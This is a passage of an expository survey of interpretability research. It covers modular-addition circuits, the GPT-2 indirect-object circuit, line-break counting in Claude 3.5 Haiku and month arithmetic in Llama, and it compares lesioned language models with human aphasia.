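The formula assumes the researcher fixes $n$ beforehand. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when they seem clear, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. Asiaee uses margins that stay valid however often someone checks. With the simplest kind, it took 1,875 tests to establish that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 recovers at least 90% of the preference for the right name. With a kind that adapts to how much the results vary, it took 102.

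Asiaee's version of recovery caps values at 1, on the grounds that extreme values may come from unnatural activations rather than a meaningful effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz want researchers to notice those cases, so it seems better to report the uncapped values too.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee simplified a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped randomly chosen units between pairs of images in both versions. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are accurate, but they support different conclusions about how well the smaller network can replace the larger one.

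Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score from showing that it measures the right thing, and the statistical rules help only with the estimate. Testing Network 2 for addition on thousands of pairs that differed only in $a$ would make the margin of error around 100% very small, but the account of $h_1$ would still be false.

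## Mechanisms worked out in trained networks

For a few behaviours, researchers have not only located the important parts of a trained network but also described the steps by which it produces its answer. Unlike compiled networks, these networks were not designed to carry out known steps, so the evidence for the steps has to come from experiments and from the weights.

### Adding by going round a circle

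Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. It began to get those right only after about 10,000 training steps, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

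In their account, the network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. For a number $a$ the angle is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combines the two inputs by the rules for adding angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally it gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

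On a clock face, each hour is 30°. 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The rules give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart and a wrong neighbour scores 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which arrange the numbers in different orders. Take 100 + 30, which is 17 modulo 113. If all five circles count equally, the scores are:

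| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle 25 is right next to 17, but on the second it is almost opposite.

The five frequencies are visible in the weights. The matrix that converts the units' activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder less than 0.55% of its magnitude. Nanda and colleagues then replaced 433 of the 512 units with short trigonometric formulas, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. This comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's replacement test, although the researchers fitted each formula to the unit it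 replaced.

Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the output scores. The other 5% seems mostly to make performance worse, since the loss also falls when scores computed from the weighted sum replace the network's own.

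Knowing the mechanism also helped explain the delayed jump. The researchers measured the five frequencies at intervals during training and found that the circles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 steps, while performance on new pairs was still poor. The jump came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Accuracy alone would not have shown the earlier progress. But the researchers could not predict when the jump would happen.

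### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that it could only add the two inputs' vectors, which meant it couldn't multiply one number's cosine by the other's. These networks still learned the task, using a different algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm.

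The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is further out at the same angle, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. The network therefore has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which simple units compute easily.

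The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness appears in the formula for the scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite points. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. That network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles.

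Two later papers dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each circle narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the original Clock and Pizza networks. In both, the inputs to a group of feed-forward units with the same frequency form a filled disc, as the Pizza account predicts. After training hundreds of networks, they conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

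The dispute is mostly about the middle step, where the network combines the two angles. Nanda and colleagues confirmed by experiment which frequencies the network uses and what its units produce, but replacing a unit's output with a formula doesn't test how the unit computed it. The networks also differ in behavior. In the original comparison, the Pizza network's outputs depended heavily on the distance between the inputs, and the Clock network's much less. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

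Most of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy fit neither name. Only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms in those networks for later study.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 Small learned from general text, so any mechanism inside it has to share the network with everything else the model does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it does indirect object identification, the task in which a sentence introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of something, and should end with "Mary". The model prefers Mary to John in 99.3% of such sentences. They proposed that it finds the names, eliminates the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over, using 26 of its 144 attention heads:

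1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the last group of heads pay less attention to John.
3. That last group, the *name movers*, attends mainly to Mary and copies her name to the output.

To find these heads, they introduced *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output for certain later components and leaves it unchanged for the rest. They started with the heads that directly affect the model's output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued backwards through the network.

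A further experiment tested whether the early heads pass on the name John or the position where John first appeared. Patching in activations from sentences with a different position lowered the preference for Mary at least 88% as much as patching the heads that receive the information. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The early heads therefore mostly pass on the position.

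If the model eliminates repeated names, repeating Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

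With all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the preference for the right name. The same paper raised the first doubts about whether the circuit was complete. Disabling all three name movers lowered the preference by only 5% because other heads took over, an early example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a stricter test by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit were complete, the preference would fall equally in both. It did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences as large as 87% of the original preference. The account also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model can't do the task when all those after the first are disabled.

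Later work made it seem even less clear which components belong to the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a search program, ACDC, that found nine of the 26 heads, and reported that these nine were enough for the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) noted that Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads, and found that a circuit's score is highly sensitive to such choices.

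The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the model's behaviour it must reproduce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a search on a normally trained model needed 1,000 connections to reproduce 85% of the behaviour, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. On a model trained to withstand misleading inputs, it needed only 2,000 for 95%.

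*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 on several variants of the sentences, such as passive ones or ones with three people, and tested each circuit on the other variants. With basic attribution patching, no circuit scored above 0.42, where 1 would match the model. The low scores could mean that each sentence type has its own circuit, but the search may be at fault, since most of the circuits also scored badly on the sentences used to find them. None of these results contradicts the three steps, but they make it doubtful that a particular list of heads is the complete mechanism.

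### Deciding where a line must break

Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to determine whether the next word fits on the current line. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line must break, whereas "tin" would fit because it would bring the line to only 46. People can see at a glance whether a word fits, but a model receives a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

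In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to break a line. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the length of the current line. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of four characters per token, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Later heads compare the result with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Finally, the model compares this room with the length of the word it is about to produce.

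The model can compare the current count with the line width because of how it stores the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions, not a straight line, even though a simple readout predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. An attention head determines where to attend by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the current count and the line width were each a single number, their product would grow with both and could not indicate that they were close. Because the positions lie on a curve, a head can rotate one set until it lines up with the other.

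In a simplified version with one circle, each character takes up 2°, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that turns every count by 16° moves 42 to 100°, where it matches the width exactly and their cosine is 1. It moves a count of 20 to 56°, where the cosine is only 0.72. Whatever the width, the match is best when eight characters are left. One head gives similar outputs at some different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end, so the model combines about three heads with different rotations. After finding one of these heads, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others.

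The researchers replaced the part of the activations that carries the count, in those six dimensions, with its average for a different count. The model then predicted line breaks as though the line had the substituted length. Removing those dimensions altogether harmed the prediction of line breaks much more than the prediction of other tokens. For the last step, the researchers derived a simple boundary from average activations and used it to classify positions in real text. In 91% of comparisons, a position where the line should break fell further on the "break" side than one where it shouldn't.

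They also used the mechanism to build a kind of visual illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark places in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium text, without changing the length of the line, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, and the strings that drew the most attention from the heads tended to disrupt it most.

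Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's counting to two kinds of brain cell. As a mouse runs along a track, each *place cell* responds at a particular spot, and *boundary cells* respond at particular distances from a wall. In the model, ten features have hill-shaped tuning curves for the position in the line, and others respond at particular distances from its end. The hill-shaped curves widen at higher counts, as animals' responses to number do. The similarity is in the tuning curves, so it isn't evidence that mice find walls by rotating one curve onto another. The model's features also came from a separately trained dictionary of 10 million features, whereas place cells are individual cells.

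The researchers did not establish how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles uncertainty in its count and words of several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated part of the work, found similar hill-shaped tuning curves in openly available models. A model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed their role in counting.

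### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 into February. Language models represent the months, like the days of the week, as points on a circle, and earlier work on modular addition had suggested that a model would find the answer by going round that circle.

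They first used distributed alignment search, the causal abstraction method that learns directions, to find where the month and the number of months are turned into an answer. This happens in the feed-forward part of layer 18. At that point in the network, they found a circle of months at the word "August" but could not find one at the end of the prompt, where the calculation takes place.

The main experiment swapped activity between two tasks. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, not 2 or February. Activity from questions with the same month as the answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. The model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting a pattern in which it answers 114 instead of 14. In the other direction, activity from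 "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February, and this worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. These results are more convincing than a high score within one task, because the researchers had trained the directions separately for each task, without optimizing them to work across tasks.

The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. On questions about months that it got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the swaps. For "twenty months after October", for example, it had computed 30 but failed to convert it into June.

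Feucht and colleagues then looked for units in layer 18 whose output weights point along the directions that carry the sum. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's units. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other units to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 units form groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. Each group computes the sum on its own circle, much as in the network that adds modulo 113. Silencing the two units that distinguish odd from even shifted the model's answers towards neighbouring months.

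How the model converts 14 into February is still unexplained. The 28 units are probably not the whole addition step, since the model made more errors without the others, mostly on large numbers. Steering with the circles worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only at ten times the natural strength, so other signals in the model may also represent the sum.

### What the successful cases had in common

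| Behaviour | Network | Was the algorithm easy to guess? | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One layer, trained only for this | Circles, perhaps, but not five at once | Weights, viewed as waves |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | Yes | Patching and attention patterns |
| Line breaks | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | In outline: count, compare, decide | Features, then the weights of attention heads |
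| Months and weekdays | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | The obvious guess was wrong | Patching, then the weights of one layer |

All four tasks are narrow, though only one of these networks is small. For each task, a short program can generate thousands of examples with correct answers and calculate every intermediate quantity the network might use, such as a sum or a character count. No such program exists for a broader task like judging whether an argument is convincing.

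*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) includes similar tests on a larger network than Llama-3.1-8B. This network is GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose smaller version has about 21 billion parameters. The interventions took so much computation that only 100 were run per condition, compared with 1,000 for the other networks. By the formula in Asiaee's work on statistical rules, 100 random tests leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The paper is also mainly about how networks encode symbolic structure, which is a narrower claim than having found a complete algorithm, so Llama's addition is a firmer example of a mechanism in a large model.

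A good guess matters because structure may be visible only in the right coordinates. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers who trained transformers on modular multiplication reported that the networks used "all frequencies" with no clear pattern. The paper relabels each number by an exponent, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Without this relabelling, someone could examine every weight and see only disorder. Guesses can also mislead, as the circle of months did, though the swaps between tasks exposed that error.

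The four cases are not a fair sample of what networks do. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that a model performs consistently well and that come up often in training, because these probably have crisper mechanisms. That is sensible advice for finding mechanisms, but it means we can't infer much from four successes about how many other behaviours have a mechanism that a person could write down.

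Researchers did not work out any of the detailed algorithms with neuroscience's methods alone. They came closest with the indirect-object circuit, where they relied mostly on patching, but that circuit's boundaries are also the most disputed. In the modular-addition network, they worked out the algorithm from the weights and confirmed it with lesions. In Llama, they used patching to find the layer and the intermediate sum, then used the weights to identify the units. The researchers in the line-break study began with only recordings and patching, and reported that "this turned out poorly". They had been looking for the wrong quantities because they did not yet know that the model keeps the length of the current line separate from the width of earlier ones.

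## Lesioned language models compared with human patients

Neuropsychologists cannot directly read the connection strengths in a brain, so for more than a century they have inferred its organisation from what people can and can't do after damage to different parts of it. Several groups now apply the same reasoning to language models. Most of this work concerns *aphasia*, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is relatively preserved. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense.

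### Double dissociation

When a patient can still name tools but can no longer name animals, the damaged area might be specialised for animals, or animals might simply be harder to name. If both tasks draw on the same resource and animals need more of it, damage to that resource will affect animals first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient who can name animals but not tools. Two such patients form a *double dissociation*, which difficulty alone can't explain, because damage to one shared resource wouldn't impair the easier task and spare the harder one.

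It is tempting to conclude that the brain has one module for animals and another for tools. But according to Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network can produce such crossed deficits without separate modules. Two units are enough to see how this could happen. Let $p$ and $q$ both have an activation of 1, and let the system name a picture correctly if the evidence reaches a threshold:

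$$\text{animals: } 2p + q \qquad \text{tools: } p + 2q$$

| State | Evidence for animals | Evidence for tools | Correct if the threshold is 2 | Correct if the threshold is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 3 | Both | Both |
| $p$ set to 0 | 1 | 2 | Tools only | Neither |
| $q$ set to 0 | 2 | 1 | Animals only | Neither |

With a threshold of 2, the two lesions produce a perfect double dissociation, even though both units contribute to both tasks. The dissociation disappears with harder pictures, which need more evidence. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on the parts of a system to different degrees, but not that each task has its own parts.

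### A language network found with a brain-imaging test

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network with a *functional localiser*, a short experiment that compares a person's brain activity when reading sentences with their activity when reading lists of non-words. Areas that respond more to sentences count as part of the network.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same test on language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the output of every layer and scored each unit by

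$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 such units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300. They lesioned these units in ten models, and compared the results with lesions of equally many randomly chosen units. The table gives average scores on three language tests.

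| Model | Intact | Top 1% of language units lesioned | Random 1% lesioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8% | 36.9% | 72.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1% | 55.9% | 76.1% |
| Average of all ten | 73.3% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

On one of the tests, the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%. The language lesion lowered LLaMA-2-13B's score on this test from 84.8% to 51.4%. Even a lesion of 0.125% of the units lowered the ten-model average on the three tests to 61.0%.

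These units clearly matter, but the random lesions are a weak control because they match only the number of units. Units that distinguish sentences from non-words may also be unusually active in general. A fairer control would be to lesion equally active units that have no preference for sentences.

The result is also not a double dissociation. People with damage confined to the language areas can largely still do arithmetic and reason about other people's thoughts, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their lesioned models can't do any task posed in words, because they no longer understand the question.

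Localisers for other abilities worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in demanding thought by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units involved in reasoning about other minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Lesioning these units had the expected effect in only three of the ten models for demanding thought and four for reasoning about other minds.

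Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these two tests on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and also lesioned the units that responded least. Lesioning the most responsive units did no more harm than the control lesions. On one set of mathematics problems, lesioning the least responsive units did significantly more harm. Units selected by the arithmetic localiser also mattered more for reasoning about beliefs than units selected by the belief localiser. A localiser records how units respond to a task, which is a poor guide to how much they contribute to it.

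### Separate units for separate kinds of task

Attribution patching avoids this weakness by selecting units for their estimated effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and computer code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A feed-forward unit's score is

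$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is its activation and $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer. A unit scores highly if its activation differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to it.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of units. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. They then lesioned the top units for one task by giving each unit its activation from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on another task. They did this for all 2,070 combinations. Setting the units to zero or to their averages gave similar results.

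| Domain of the lesioned units | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All combinations | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain, which raises the overall figure. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19%. That is still far above the loss across domains, and the pattern held in all six models.

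The earlier work did not find this double dissociation, probably because the two groups chose their units differently. Comparing sentences with non-words identifies the units a model needs to process any text. Han and colleagues' language tasks identify units that help it choose between, say, "man" and "men", and a model can lose those units and still process a question about physics.

Han and colleagues conclude that models develop "the same modular organization" as the human brain. The evidence for separate sets of units is strong, but the comparison with the brain is looser. They assigned tasks to domains based on what is known about each brain network, and many of the tasks have never been used in brain-scanning studies. Some of the overlap in units between tasks may also come from the answers. Arithmetic and number sorting both end in a number, so they would share any units that distinguish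 one number from another in the output, even if the reasoning had nothing in common. As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it unlikely that the separation reflects only the different vocabulary of the tasks, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the shared answers, because GPT-2 seldom produces the right number.

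Most of the units for all four domains lie in the same middle and late layers, so the domains are separated only at the level of individual units. A stroke, by contrast, destroys whatever is in one region. Damage to a whole layer could affect every domain at once.

### Aphasia symptoms in five small models

Roll and colleagues made cruder lesions, closer to those of a stroke, in five models with about a billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion zeroed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They lesioned seven kinds of matrix, four in attention and three in the feed-forward layers. The lesioned models answered 20 prompts that asked them to produce connected text, show that they understood words and sentences, or repeat something. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the resulting 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms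 of aphasia. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

Every symptom on the list appeared in the models' answers. At least one appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. Feed-forward lesions led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. This contrast appeared in all three families, and it remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that did similar amounts of damage.

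The contrast is reliable but small. If each kind of lesion is represented by its list of symptom rates, the distance between the two lists is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - f_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $f_i$ are the rates of symptom $i$ after attention and feed-forward lesions. Over all lesions this distance was 3.7 percentage points, and it was 8.1 points for lesions that removed a whole matrix.

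The effects also depended on the depth of the lesion. Problems with grammar, such as missing function words, were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, while halting speech and false starts were most common after lesions about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

The differences between models and people were much larger than those between kinds of lesion:

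| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off the topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Human experts scored 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from models. In the people's texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with only three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty of the people's texts fitted the description of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

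Some of the repetition occurs because the models always produced the most probable next token, which encourages loops. This doesn't obviously explain why they so rarely had trouble finding words. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of human aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and that not every damaged language system would produce them.

Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, possibly because other layers compensated. Roll and colleagues also lesioned several layers at once. Removing a quarter of the weights in one kind of feed-forward matrix caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, while the same damage to one kind of attention matrix caused them in 2%. The detailed results, including those on depth, apply only to small models.

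### Studies that report human-like aphasias

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported a much closer resemblance in *Bridging Brains and Models*. They used OLMoE, a model whose router sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer. They found the experts that mattered most for grammar and for meaning by overwriting the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers. They report that damaging the grammar experts together produced something close to Broca's aphasia, while damaging the meaning experts produced something close to Wernicke's. Retraining the undamaged experts on everyday conversations then restored a significant part of the lost ability.

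In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia, identified the components that contributed most to this learning, and damaged up to 2% of these components in the original model. They measured the damage with the parts of a standard clinical test that work in writing. A score below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia, and the intact models scored only slightly higher, between 93.97 and 94.82. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size.

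This shows that the chosen components matter, but the score measures an aphasia's severity, not its type. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, which could mean only that it did more damage. Showing a double dissociation would require separate scores for speech and comprehension, with one lesion impairing speech more and the other impairing comprehension more. A classifier recognised the intended type in 80% to 95% of outputs, but these came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. The evidence that the lesions themselves produced different types is a few sample answers. For example, OLMoE with the Broca lesion answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes".

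*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests whether such lesions produce specific types of aphasia. Its classifier labels a text as normal speech, one of three kinds of aphasic speech, or a "model scramble", which is broken output that only a machine produces. The method of an earlier study, *Emergent modularity in large language models*, picks the lesions whose outputs most resemble patients' speech. In 42 combinations of model, task and target, this method never produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech, and human experts judged its outputs to be scrambles.

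A search guided by the classifier did much better. It disables attention heads, starting with those that, when disabled alone, make the answer look most like the target, until the classifier gives the target a probability above one half. Then it restores every head that didn't need to be disabled. Across 11 models, this produced the target in 54 of 66 attempts.

The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When disabling a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. A lesion that made a model retell Cinderella like a patient with Broca's aphasia also damaged its other answers, but only one of 184 answers to new prompts was of the intended type. In a human patient, Broca's aphasia affects speech on other topics too. The search had therefore found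 heads whose loss made one answer resemble a patient's speech, not a part of the model whose loss causes Broca's aphasia.

Steering carried over better. The researchers steered a model using the difference between its average activations on patients' speech and on healthy people's speech. On prompts not used to calculate that difference, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, but in only 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's aphasia. However, the model in this experiment is undamaged. It was given transcripts of aphasic speech, and the steering makes it write in the same way. This is better evidence that the model represents how patients speak than that any part of it performs the function of the brain areas the patients lost.

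### Stroke data as an outside reference

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (February 2026), Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues proposed using stroke patients as an external standard for research on language models. They argue that researchers lack an independent way to check which parts of a model are necessary for language, whereas stroke studies have linked particular errors to damage in particular parts of the brain.

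Their test had four steps:

1. They fitted equations that predict the damage in each of 24 brain areas from a patient's mixture of errors. They had usable data from 214 patients for naming pictures and 184 for completing sentences.
2. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a model with 13 billion parameters that handles images and text, gave it the same two tests, and sorted its errors into the same categories.
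3. They entered the model's errors into the equations, which returned the brain damage that a patient with those errors would be expected to have.
4. They compared this prediction with the average damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the average damage in five random patients.

The prediction fitted the similar patients better than random ones in 67% of about 2,000 lesions for naming and 68% of about 2,200 for sentence completion, compared with 50% by chance. The improvement was small, with a median gain in correlation of 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentence completion.

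The main problem is that the test would probably succeed without a language model. The equations relate these patients' errors to their brain damage. Given any plausible mixture of errors, even a random one, they should predict damage resembling that of patients who make those errors. The same applies to the finding that the model's errors of meaning pointed to one set of brain areas and its errors of sound to another, since the equations were fitted to patient data containing that link. The comparison doesn't use the location of the lesion in the model. The control should have replaced the model's errors with invented ones, but it replaced the similar patients with random ones instead.

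The study does show that noise in a model's weights can produce mixtures of naming errors within the human range. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) goes further and reports that particular lesions reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. Because a profile has only a few error rates, a search through many lesions has a good chance of finding a match, which makes the mismatches more interesting. The model rarely replaced a word with a real word that sounds similar, an error that dominates some patients' profiles. Fridriksson and colleagues also found few sound errors. They suggest that this is because a person must assemble a word from its sounds, while a model picks whole tokens and has no such step to damage.

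### What a matching symptom implies about mechanism

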